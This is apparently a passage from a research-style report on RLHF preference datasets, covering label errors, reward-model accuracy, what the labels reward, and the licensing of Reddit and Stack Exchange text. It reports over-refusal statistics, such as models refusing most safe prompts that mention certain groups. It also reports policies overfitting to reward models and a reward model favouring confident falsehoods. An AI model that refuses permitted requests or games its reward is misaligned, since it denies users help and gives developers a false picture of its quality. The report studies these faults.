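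The experiment does not settle this, because the researchers also changed how they evaluated the models. They told workers in the new tests to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The older policies had learned from labels by workers without that instruction, so they were at a disadvantage. In these tests, policies trained on machine labels were less harmful than the older policies at the same level of helpfulness. A fairer comparison of human and machine labels would have used new human labels collected under the new instruction.

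### What counts as harmless in the data

Chehbouni and colleagues checked how good the "harmless" replies are. They read 400 conversations to develop three categories, then labeled a random 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 conversations that end with the reply marked as less harmful.

| Category | What the assistant does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
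| Unhelpful | Writes nonsense, repeats the question, fails to understand it or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about minorities | 43.7% |

Only about one in eight of the replies labeled as better was a good answer. This share is approximate because the researchers did the labeling themselves, with only one person labeling each conversation. But the result is what one would expect from the way Anthropic collected the data. Workers clicked on the toxic reply, and the failed one was labeled "better" by default, without anyone having to consider it good. It is therefore not strictly accurate to say, as Chehbouni and colleagues do, that workers preferred a failed reply to a toxic one.

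The audit also found prompts that could hardly provoke harm, such as a question about whether time only flows forward. Chehbouni and colleagues blame the lack of a definition of harm, but some of these prompts may instead come from workers who followed Anthropic's suggestion to test the model with nonsense. In either case, a pair about a harmless topic such as alphabet soup counts as much in training as a pair about violent crime.

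To see what models learn from the data, the researchers chose three older language models without extensive safety training and trained them on it. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains both unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
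|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Both parts | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Both parts | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Both parts | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The harmlessness data clearly taught the models to refuse and, to some extent, to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. But the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of these answers may reflect confusion rather than caution. GPT-2 trained on both parts of the data used the word "sorry" in 20% of its answers, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part alone. It often apologized for not understanding, a habit it probably learned from the many unhelpful replies marked as better.

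Refusals also depended on which group a prompt mentioned. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness prompts, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted 50 identity terms into each of 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but 20% of those that mentioned older people.

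When the researchers removed every training pair whose prompt contained one of the identity terms, refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia. Refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, though proportionally less for GPT-2 and OPT. The identity terms seem to explain part of the excessive caution in those two models. All three models are small, and Anthropic's results suggest that larger ones would be better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

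Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a consequence of making models safe. They argue that much of this trade-off comes from poor data and crude objectives. Bai and colleagues had already attributed part of the conflict to how they collected their data, although they expected some of it to be real. Both groups can be right. No reply can satisfy someone who wants instructions for a murder and also be harmless, but a model can be harmless without refusing safe questions just because they mention African Americans.

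### How many labels are wrong?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for mistakes in the labels. They trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the pairs in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the score of the reply labeled worse from the score of the reply labeled better, then averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the reply labeled worse scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained on those labels.

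Taken alone, the 25% figure is weak evidence of mistakes. Anthropic's final reward model disagreed with 26–33% of the labels in its test sets, so 25% is close to the normal error rate for such models. The ten models also learned from the same data and probably share its biases.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, then sorted the pairs by score gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the workers on 95.6% of the pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and only 16.4% of those with the lowest. Some of the pairs with gaps near zero have no obvious winner. In one, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both replies ask what kind the user has in mind.

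The researchers also divided the training data into ten equal parts by score gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest parts did worse than chance on the validation data, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The below-chance result is partly due to the selection method, which picked pairs that contradict what models learn from the rest. Reversing the labels on those pairs made them useful for training. When GPT-4 judged the final policies, correcting or softening the suspect labels clearly improved results on harmful prompts and had a smaller benefit on ordinary requests.

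*RLTHF* (2025) used the same approach and reversed the 25% of labels that a reward model disputed. A policy trained on the original labels beat its starting model only 51.0% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained on the altered labels. The gain shows that the altered labels were easier to learn from but does not prove that each reversal was correct.

Another estimate is much higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts label noise in the dataset at 39%. Anthropic's agreement figure suggests how estimates can differ so much. If its researchers were always right, their 63% agreement with the workers would mean that 37% of the workers' labels were wrong. If researchers and workers were equally likely to make a mistake, and did so independently, the error rate e would satisfy

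(1 − e)² + e² = 0.63

which gives e ≈ 0.25. The closeness to the published estimates may be a coincidence, but the same 63% can imply either rate, depending on whose judgment counts as correct. Both calculations also assume that every pair has a right answer. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that this dataset contains many more pairs of similar replies than the others it examined, and for such pairs two careful people could easily disagree without either being wrong.

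*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged the 450 most suspicious of the 8,552 test pairs and counted only the errors that AI models confirmed on review. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. The largest count is 2.2% of the test pairs, but the models did not review the other 8,102, so these counts do not give a total error rate. In 49 of the 191 cases, the reviewing model did not choose the other reply either, so reversing the label would not have fixed the error.

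## Do these datasets agree about what makes a response better?

OpenAI's labelers judged summaries, Anthropic's workers judged chatbot replies, and Reddit's users voted on one another's comments. A label that looks wrong by one group's standard may be right by another's. In 2023, developers of open reward models mostly trained on several of the datasets at once without addressing this problem. Their models still help show whether the datasets agree, because anyone can test how well a model trained on some of them predicts the labels in another.

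### The pooled reward models of 2023

OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* (2023) appeared in January of that year. It had three sources of training data: OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons, its WebGPT comparisons of long answers to questions, and a set of synthetic pairs. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) followed on 1 February and added Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. OpenAssistant gives the accuracy of both versions on validation pairs:

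| Source of the validation pairs | First version | Second version, with Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| TL;DR comparisons | 72.2% | 71.5% |
| Synthetic pairs | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Anthropic | 55.6% | 69.3% |

The first version was only slightly better than chance at predicting the choices of Anthropic's workers. Adding their data to the training set raised its accuracy on those choices by almost 14 points and lowered its accuracy on summaries by less than one point. The datasets seem to reflect different standards, but one model can learn to predict both, assuming nothing else important changed between the versions. OpenAssistant suspects that a surface pattern reveals the better answer in the synthetic pairs, which makes the near-perfect score on them less impressive.

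Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, pooled far more data for UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters. Nearly half of the pairs were new, and their labels came from GPT-4. The researchers gave each of 63,967 instructions to four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored the four answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The other pairs came from three older datasets. To see what these contributed, the researchers also trained a model on UltraFeedback alone:

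| Dataset | Pairs in UltraRM's mixture | Accuracy on this dataset, UltraFeedback alone | Accuracy on this dataset, full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | – | – |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 198,556 | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 118,263 | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| TL;DR comparisons | 92,858 | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| WebGPT | None | 65.1% | 65.2% |

The older datasets raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points on their own test pairs but barely raised it on WebGPT, which was in neither training mixture. The model learned how those datasets' labelers and voters choose, and there is little sign that its judgment improved elsewhere, though WebGPT is only one test. The model trained on UltraFeedback alone still predicted about two-thirds of the labels in every dataset, so GPT-4's standards overlap a good deal with those of all four groups of people.

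### Replications with new judges

In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) repeated OpenAI's summarization experiment and Anthropic's helpfulness experiment with open models of up to 20 billion parameters. For summarization, they trained a reward model on 92,534 TL;DR comparisons, then trained policies to score highly on it. Annotators preferred summaries from the 6- and 20-billion-parameter policies more than 70% of the time over summaries from models of the same size trained only to imitate the posters' own summaries.

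For helpfulness, the researchers used the first two rounds of Anthropic's data. Their best reward model predicted 72% of the held-out labels, and the policies beat the imitating models at least 60% of the time at every size from 160 million parameters up. When training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak, the policies overfitted to the reward model, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies had.

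These results partly address the objection that OpenAI's labelers both supplied the training data and judged the outcome. Havrilla and colleagues ran their own evaluation, presumably with different people, and the policies still won, so the labels must have captured something that other readers also want.

The researchers also trained policies directly on the labels, without a reward model, using an offline method called implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). They gave the chosen text in each pair a reward of +1 and the rejected text −1. This worked better than using the reward model's scores, probably because those scores sometimes rank the rejected text higher. On TL;DR, the resulting policies wrote shorter summaries than models trained by imitation, but annotators often preferred them because they covered the key points better. This means the TL;DR labels reflect more than a preference for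 length.

In another experiment, Havrilla and colleagues labeled pairs of replies without humans, by assuming that the larger model's reply was better. A reward model trained on these pairs ranked new ones correctly more than 90% of the time but predicted only 61% of Anthropic's labels. A reward model trained on Anthropic's labels picked the larger model's reply 78% of the time. The gap between 61% and 78% is partly due to Anthropic's labels being harder to predict. The best reward model got only 72% of them right, so 61% is half of the achievable improvement over chance, while 78% is about 70% of the achievable improvement on the model-size pairs. Anthropic's workers evidently tended to prefer the replies of more capable models, but their choices also depended heavily on other things.

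### Low scores on the old test sets

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 reward models. Most of the benchmark consists of new pairs of answers in which people verified that one is better, for example because the other contains a bug. A section called "Prior Sets" contains older test pairs from Anthropic, SHP and the TL;DR comparisons. It has half the weight of the other sections because it is noisy and lacks clearly defined tasks. The leading models scored 97–99% on ordinary chat, but none of the top 20 scored above 75.3% on Prior Sets.

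The researchers attribute such scores to disagreement between annotators, which they say limits accuracy to between 60% and 70%. But a reward model can be right more often than two annotators agree. If Anthropic's researchers and workers each erred on a quarter of the pairs, as their 63% agreement could imply, a model that always knew the better reply would still match 75% of the workers' labels. Some models in the benchmark do score that high on one dataset:

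| Reward model | Anthropic's helpfulness data | SHP | TL;DR comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B trained on Anthropic's data | 75.7% | 63.1% | 58.1% |
| SteamSHP, 3 billion parameters | 63.3% | 79.6% | 53.2% |
| OpenAssistant's second version | 70.9% | 33.8% | 76.7% |
| UltraRM | 66.9% | 75.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to judge | 68.3% | 66.8% | 68.1% |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 51.7% | 43.5% | 56.4% |

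Models trained on one dataset tend to do well on it and worse on the others. A prompted GPT-4 Turbo correctly predicted about two-thirds of the labels in each of the three datasets, close to what Cui and colleagues found for a model trained only on GPT-4's scores.

Noise cannot explain OpenAssistant's 33.8% on SHP. Random errors in the labels pull accuracy toward 50% but never below it, and a gap of 16 points is too large to be chance with 1,741 test pairs. The model must be favoring some feature that Reddit's voters disfavored, or the reverse. Cui and colleagues measured 53.9% for the same model on their own selection of SHP pairs, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Lambert and colleagues had kept pairs with larger differences in votes, which should have made the better comment easier to recognize for a model that shared the voters' standard. Neither paper identifies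 the feature responsible.

Zephyr's scores show that low accuracy can also come from the model. Its developers trained it on UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues also used to train a reward model that scored 67–68% on these three datasets. Zephyr was trained with direct preference optimization, so RewardBench scores each response by how much more probable training made it. Most models trained this way did badly on the older datasets, even when they did well on the rest of the benchmark. Lambert and colleagues take this as a reason to study the limitations of the older datasets, but it is at least as much a reason to study the scoring method.

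The datasets disagree most sharply about safety. When one answer refused a dangerous request and the other complied, the second version of OpenAssistant's reward model preferred the refusal 82% of the time. UltraRM, whose developers used only the helpful half of Anthropic's data, preferred it at most 30% of the time. Including harmlessness data may not be enough to make a model prefer refusals, since PairRM, another open model trained on Anthropic's data, preferred them only 9% of the time.

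### Noise, audiences and qualities

Poor prediction from one dataset to another can have at least three causes, and they would lead to different results if researchers labeled the same pairs again or trained on a mixture:

| Cause | If the same person labels again | If many people label | If datasets are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The label often changes | The majority becomes more reliable | Random errors largely cancel out |
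| Different audiences | The label stays the same | Groups remain divided | The larger group prevails |
| Different qualities | The label changes if the question does | People agree once they share a question | The model can learn both if the prompt shows which one applies |

All three seem to be present. Taking the majority of three labels made OpenAI's labelers agree more closely with its researchers because it reduced noise. Testing for different audiences requires knowing who supplied each label. OpenAI's TL;DR release identifies its workers by number, and *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses these numbers to train personalized reward models. Forum votes can't be used this way because a total score doesn't show who cast each vote.

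Cui and colleagues showed that changing what a judge is asked can affect a reward model's results, even when the judge stays the same. In one version of their data, GPT-4 scored four answers side by side on four separate qualities. In another, it scored each answer separately, giving it a single overall score. Reward models trained on the two versions, each mixed with the same older datasets, got 65.2% and 62.0% respectively on WebGPT.

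Results from training on mixed datasets suggest that the datasets disagree more because they reward different qualities than because their labels contain random errors. OpenAssistant's second version learned Anthropic's labels and could still judge summaries, and Anthropic's researchers had found the same with their large models. Posts to be summarized look nothing like conversations, so a model can apply a different standard to each. None of these studies compared the raters directly by asking paid annotators to judge SHP's comments or Reddit users to judge Anthropic's replies.

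### Scale, label noise and similarity

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* compares datasets using three measures that don't require knowing the right answer. It covers Anthropic's data, UltraFeedback, a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each dataset.

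The researchers measured how accuracy grows with the number of training pairs. Models trained on 10–25% of Anthropic's data already reached 95% of their final accuracy, while those trained on SafeRLHF needed at least half of its pairs. Dataset size may explain much of this difference, since half of SafeRLHF's 30,000 pairs is about as many as a tenth of Anthropic's. The researchers reject this explanation because accuracy levels off sooner on the Arena data, which is similar in size to SafeRLHF.

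On RewardBench, the choice of dataset mattered more than the amount of data. Adding data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, Anthropic's data was best for reasoning, and SafeRLHF was best for safety. On safety, 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs beat 140,000 of Anthropic's.

To measure sensitivity to label noise, the researchers reversed 30% of the labels at random. Models trained on UltraFeedback and the Arena votes kept 92–95% of their original accuracy. Those trained on Anthropic's data kept 79–93%, the lowest share for three of the four models tested. The researchers call all four datasets extremely robust, but this measure overstates robustness because even random guessing keeps much of the original accuracy. If a model was originally right on 70% of pairs, guessing would be right on 50%, which is 71% of the original accuracy. A model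 that keeps 79% is right on only about 55% of pairs and has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

As more labels were reversed, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, and they did so faster for Anthropic's data and the Arena votes than for the others. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's labels contained more errors to begin with, and the arithmetic of random errors supports this. With clean labels, reversing 30% leaves 0.4 of each preference's distance from an even split. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, only 0.5 of that distance was left to start with, and the same reversals reduce it to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The test doesn't measure systematic errors, such as a bias toward early comments, because the researchers reversed labels at random.

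The last measure, information content, is how similar the two responses in a pair are. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the two lists. Leaving out pairs of similar responses, which are common in Anthropic's data, helped only the smallest model. For models with a billion or more parameters, training only on dissimilar pairs worked about as well as training on a random sample of the same size.

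### What the labels reward

Accuracy figures show that datasets disagree but not what they disagree about. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for the features that explain the labels in seven datasets, including SHP and Anthropic's data. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers.

They first converted both responses of a pair into lists of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learned to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and described it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only descriptions that matched the feature's values there. Finally, they estimated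 how each feature relates to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

Here α is a constant, and β shows whether responses with the feature win more or less often than others of the same length. The features improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as a 3-billion-parameter reward model did, so they cover much of what decides the labels, but not all.

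To compare the datasets directly, the researchers had a language model mark a set of general features in 10,000 pairs from each. Two of the other datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, come from annotators who talked with chatbots about values.

| Feature of a response | Reddit votes (SHP) | Paid annotators | LMArena visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of advice | Wins more often | Wins less often in Anthropic's data | Wins more often |
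| Informal tone | Wins more often | Wins less often in Anthropic's data and PRISM | Wins more often |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Wins more often | Wins less often in Community Alignment | Not reported |
| Refusal of a harmful request | Not reported | Wins more often in Anthropic's data | Wins less often |
| Direct, relevant answer | Wins more often | Wins more often | Wins more often |

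Some of these effects are small. In SHP, a comment's chance of winning rises by 3 percentage points if it contains a joke instead of advice, by 7 if its language is informal, and by 10 if it contains an anecdote or encouragement instead of practical guidance. The largest effect in LMArena is for refusing, which lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 points.

People who vote for their own enjoyment may like jokes while paid workers do not, but the responses also differ. A joke on Reddit comes from a person who chose to make it, while a joke in Anthropic's data comes from a chatbot that someone had asked for help. SHP's time rule may also contribute, because it favors any feature common in late comments. The study measures correlations, so it cannot separate these explanations.

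The forum users and the workers both favor confident answers, and this agreement is not entirely reassuring either. In SHP, definitive answers without qualifications gain 8 points, and in Anthropic's data, replies that express uncertainty or deflect the question lose 14. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from this to avoid expressing any doubt, which fits the earlier finding that Anthropic's reward model preferred confident falsehoods to admissions of ignorance. Pooling the two datasets would strengthen this preference rather than correct it.

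The researchers also warn that contradictory preferences in a mixture of datasets may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways. Results from the pooled reward models suggest that this danger is limited when the datasets' prompts look different, but it grows as the prompts become more alike. For example, a chatbot user might ask for the kind of advice people seek on Reddit, and the model will have learned two standards for answering.

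### What replaced the old data

Preference data labeled by models has taken over much of the older datasets' role in training. Newer collections now build on UltraFeedback. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, keeps its prompts but generates new responses and uses active learning to select which pairs to label. It also reports that training on the original UltraFeedback labels raised a model's average score on four benchmarks by 3.6 to 18.1 points depending on the tuning algorithm, so a dataset's apparent quality depends partly on how developers use it.

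Other developers went back to smaller, carefully selected sets of human comparisons, such as HelpSteer3. Stack Exchange is the main recent exception among the older sources. Its votes supplied the training data for WorldPM in 2025.

Researchers now use the original datasets mainly to test methods. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) runs its experiments on Stack Overflow votes, Anthropic's data, the TL;DR comparisons and UltraFeedback, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 use Anthropic's data or SHP in the same way.

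It is harder to establish whether leaving out the old data improves a reward model. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on two mixtures. The first model, trained on Anthropic's data, SHP, UltraFeedback and the TL;DR comparisons, scored 55.0% on RewardBench's safety section and 62.4% on reasoning. The second, trained on what the paper describes as all the open datasets the group had collected, scored 87.8% on safety and 86.4% on reasoning. But the first model was built on LLaMA 2 and the second on the newer LLaMA 3, and the second mixture was broader, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing any data.

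Cui and colleagues' 2023 experiment is cleaner because the starting model stayed the same. Leaving out the older datasets lowered accuracy on those datasets' own test pairs and made no difference on WebGPT. The later finding that pooling nearly all the popular open datasets worked no better than a curated selection also suggests that the older data is mostly redundant, but doesn't show that it does harm.

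Correcting labels may be better than discarding them. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety section of RewardBench 2, the 2025 successor to RewardBench. The model scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which voters had most clearly voted against a refusal. The score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other sections. They did not try the same correction on SHP or Anthropic's data.

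## Who owned the text, and on what terms was it reused?

Anyone can download these datasets, and researchers have relabeled, filtered and pooled them without asking the people who wrote the text. News publishers, Reddit users and Stack Exchange users own most of that text, but only the Stack Exchange users had agreed to an open license.

### From the writer to the download

In 2023, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers checked the licenses of 1,858 text datasets used to train language models, including several of the datasets below (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*).

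| Dataset | Who wrote the text | How the text reached the dataset | Stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Journalists, with the publishers holding the copyright | A script fetched archived copies of the articles | No open license from the publishers; Hugging Face labels its copy Apache 2.0 |
| Webis-TLDR-17 | Reddit users | Bauhaus-Universität Weimar searched a public archive of Reddit posts | CC BY 4.0 |
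| OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons | Reddit users and OpenAI's models | OpenAI selected posts from the Webis corpus | CC BY 4.0, according to Mahari and colleagues |
| Stack Exchange Preferences | Stack Exchange users | Hugging Face processed the site's own data files | CC BY-SA |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | Reddit users | Stanford's team collected comments through Reddit's programming interface | None named |
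| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | Paid workers and Anthropic's models | Anthropic recorded the conversations | MIT |

CC BY is a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy and adapt a work, even commercially, if they credit its author. CC BY-SA adds a "share-alike" condition, so anyone who publishes an adaptation must put it under the same license. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses are permissive, like CC BY, but were designed for software.

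Hermann and colleagues released a script for downloading the CNN and Daily Mail articles from the Internet Archive instead of publishing the text, so each research group made its own copy. Other people later posted the extracted text for direct download, which is how most researchers now get it. The dataset's Hugging Face page lists an Apache license, which may apply to the code rather than the articles. According to Mahari and colleagues, contributors to dataset sites often mistake a license on a project's code for one on its data.

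The license records for OpenAI's comparisons also differ. A software index classifies the license file in the project's code repository, OpenAI's *summarize-from-feedback* (2020), only as "other". This doesn't necessarily contradict the CC BY label, since code and data can have separate terms.

### What a license on a compilation covers

People can license only the rights they hold. The makers of a dataset may own the copyright in the annotations they add and, in the United States, in their selection and arrangement of the material. The European Union gives database makers a separate right. None of these rights makes them owners of the posts in the dataset, but Mahari and colleagues found that most developers seem to assume they alone own their datasets.

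The CC BY license on Webis-TLDR-17 therefore lets people copy whatever the researchers in Weimar contributed. It can't by itself give permission to copy a Reddit user's account of a breakup, because that user never agreed to CC BY. OpenAI's comparisons combine users' posts, which the Weimar researchers selected, with OpenAI's machine-written summaries and its labelers' choices. Crediting OpenAI and the Weimar researchers meets their conditions but doesn't change the users' rights.

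Stack Exchange users agree to license their posts under CC BY-SA, so the permission comes from the writer and extends to everyone who receives the text. A company that publishes pairs of answers must credit the people who wrote them and keep the same license. It is unsettled whether the share-alike condition also applies to a reward model trained on the pairs, because courts have yet to decide whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data.

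An answer's vote score is a fact, which US copyright law doesn't protect. A list of scores without the answers would probably raise few copyright problems, but it would be useless for training a reward model. A site that wants to control the use of its votes has to rely mainly on contracts and technical barriers.

In the United States, developers who use posts without permission usually rely on fair use, an exception to copyright that courts apply case by case. They argue that training turns the posts into something new, extracts general patterns and does little harm to the market for the originals. Mahari and colleagues expect this argument to be weaker for material created specifically to train models, since the new use has the same purpose as the original. Fair use may therefore cover the Reddit posts in OpenAI's comparisons better than it covers the labels, but OpenAI licensed the labels,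 which it could not do for the posts.

### Stanford's account of its own permission

Stanford is unusually open about SHP's legal position in the dataset's card, the page that describes it. The team collected the comments under the terms of Reddit's API, the interface through which programs read the site, and did not contact Reddit or sign an agreement. Under the API terms, users own what they post, and Reddit gives developers a "non-exclusive, non-transferable, non-sublicensable, and revocable" license to copy and display it.

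Reddit's license is non-transferable and non-sublicensable, so Stanford couldn't extend it to people who download SHP. Reddit could also revoke it. Permission to copy and display a comment does not obviously include permission to publish it in a dataset or train a model on it. People who download SHP benefit from Stanford's work in selecting and pairing comments, but they get no permission from Reddit or its users, so they have to rely on fair use or a similar exception.

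The card doesn't name a license for Stanford's own contribution either, although the team reserves the right to change "this license". Mahari and colleagues therefore list SHP's license as unspecified. The Stanford team also disclaims responsibility for what others do with the data.

Stanford points out that others had done the same. Facebook's researchers released ELI5 in 2019 without a license, and Anthropic had reported using Reddit data as a source of preferences. These precedents suggest that researchers considered the practice normal, but they don't establish that it was legal. They still matter in practice because Mahari and colleagues found that developers consider how widely others use a dataset when deciding whether it is too risky.

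### Pushshift and deleted posts

Much of the Reddit data used in research came from Pushshift, an archive Jason Baumgartner began in 2015. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes monthly files containing 651,778,198 submissions and 5,601,331,385 comments from June 2005 to April 2019. Völske and colleagues had searched an earlier version of the archive for TL;DR lines, so the Reddit posts used in OpenAI's comparisons also came from Pushshift.

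Pushshift was popular because it was more convenient than Reddit's own interface. It let researchers search the full text of old posts and retrieve five times as many results per request. By late 2019, more than 100 peer-reviewed papers had used it. Baumgartner and colleagues call the dataset reusable because its origin is clear and users only have to cite Pushshift. Those terms don't address what the people who wrote the posts had agreed to.

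Each record in the archive includes the time when Pushshift copied it. If a user later deletes a post, it disappears from Reddit, but the archive still has the original text, which can pass into Webis-TLDR-17 and then into OpenAI's comparisons. Webis (2017), the Weimar group's page for its corpus, links to Zenodo, a repository that gives each dataset a permanent identifier. This permanence helps researchers repeat one another's experiments on the same data, but it conflicts with a user's wish to withdraw a post. Even if a repository removes a post on request, the copies people have already downloaded remain.

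SHP excludes comments whose authors had deleted their accounts before Stanford collected the data, but not those whose authors did so later. The dataset includes post and comment identifiers, so someone training a model could check which ones still exist, though nothing requires them to.

No Reddit users individually agreed to have their posts used to train reward models. In the researchers' defense, the posts were public, most users had pseudonyms, and Reddit allowed programs to read the site. But about two-thirds of the posts OpenAI selected asked for relationship advice, and people who asked strangers for such advice in 2012 could hardly have foreseen this use. OpenAI's labelers and Anthropic's workers, by contrast, knew they were producing data for a company and were paid for it.

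### Missing and wrong license labels

People who want to follow a dataset's terms often can't find them. Mahari and colleagues compared the license information on three popular sites with what the datasets' creators had stated. GitHub listed no license for 72% of the datasets, Hugging Face for 69% and Papers with Code for 70%. The researchers searched papers and project pages, which reduced the share without a known license to about 31%.

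The paper's headline error rate of more than 50% counts missing labels as errors. On Hugging Face, the listed category of permitted use matched the researchers' finding for only 35% of datasets. In about three-quarters of the mismatches, the site listed no license although the creators had stated one. A missing license inconveniences cautious developers but seldom leads them to break a condition unknowingly.

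The license labels that were present were often unreliable. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, but the researchers confirmed this for only 176. They found no license from the creators for 164, and the other 122 were restricted to noncommercial or academic use.

A more recent audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,015 datasets labeled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD license. These licenses require people to pass on the license text and copyright notices. The license text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among GitHub applications with the same licenses, 74.2% had both, so the problem lies more with AI developers' habits than with the licenses.

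Webis' *tldr-17*, the Hugging Face copy of the TL;DR corpus, is tagged CC BY 4.0, but none of its four files is a license. This is less serious than it would be for an MIT-licensed dataset, because CC BY lets distributors link to the license instead of including its full text.

The two audits treat missing licenses differently. Mahari and colleagues argue that dataset creators who state no license have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the dataset as open to commercial use, depending on where they are and how much risk they accept. Jewitt and colleagues warn that without a valid license, default copyright applies and only the author may copy the work. This is closer to how copyright normally works, because leaving out a license does not grant permission. Many developers do treat unlicensed datasets as open, though, and the risk is small if the creators published the data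 for others to use. For SHP, the missing license is the smaller problem, because Stanford could not have licensed the users' comments anyway.

Using a language model's labels instead of forum votes brings a different restriction. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. About 12% of the audited datasets contain annotations made with OpenAI's models, as does UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Because these terms are a contract rather than a copyright license, they may not bind people who only download such a dataset.

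### Reddit and Stack Exchange change their terms

In 2020, Baumgartner and colleagues named Reddit and Stack Exchange among the platforms that still offered researchers open access, after Facebook and Twitter had restricted theirs. Reddit and Stack Exchange also restricted access in 2023, when companies were training chatbots on their text.

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for large-scale use of its API. Its new terms also forbid developers to train AI models on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. Reddit cut off Pushshift in May and later restored access only for Reddit's volunteer moderators. SHP's dataset card dates from March 2023, so it describes the earlier terms. SHP-2 appeared in July, after the new terms took effect, though the team may have collected the comments before then.

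The cutoff ended open collection, but existing copies stayed in circulation. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026), for example, uses posts from a Pushshift collection that runs to December 2022.

Reddit then licensed its content to Google and OpenAI in 2024. The deals are reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Neowin's *Reddit takes legal action, says Anthropic trained Claude on Reddit posts* (2025). They cover Reddit's content in general, not just preference data. Reddit didn't have to ask each user, because its user agreement gives it a broad license that it can pass on to other companies.

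Stack Exchange had regularly published its users' questions and answers as free data files. It stopped in June 2023, then resumed within weeks after users protested. In 2024, it signed agreements with Google and OpenAI and moved the files from the Internet Archive to its own site. People who download them there must log in and acknowledge that the files are not for training large language models. If they pass the files on for that purpose, Stack Exchange may refuse them future downloads.

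This condition is hard to reconcile with the posts' CC BY-SA license, which is irrevocable and lets anyone reuse them for any purpose. Stack Exchange can decide whom it gives the text to, but neither it nor its users can withdraw the rights of people who already have it. When some users deleted or defaced their answers in protest against the OpenAI deal, moderators restored the answers and suspended accounts. Hugging Face's pairs therefore still have a stronger legal basis than Stanford's Reddit pairs, provided that people who republish them follow the attribution and share-alike conditions.

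### Reddit's suit against Anthropic

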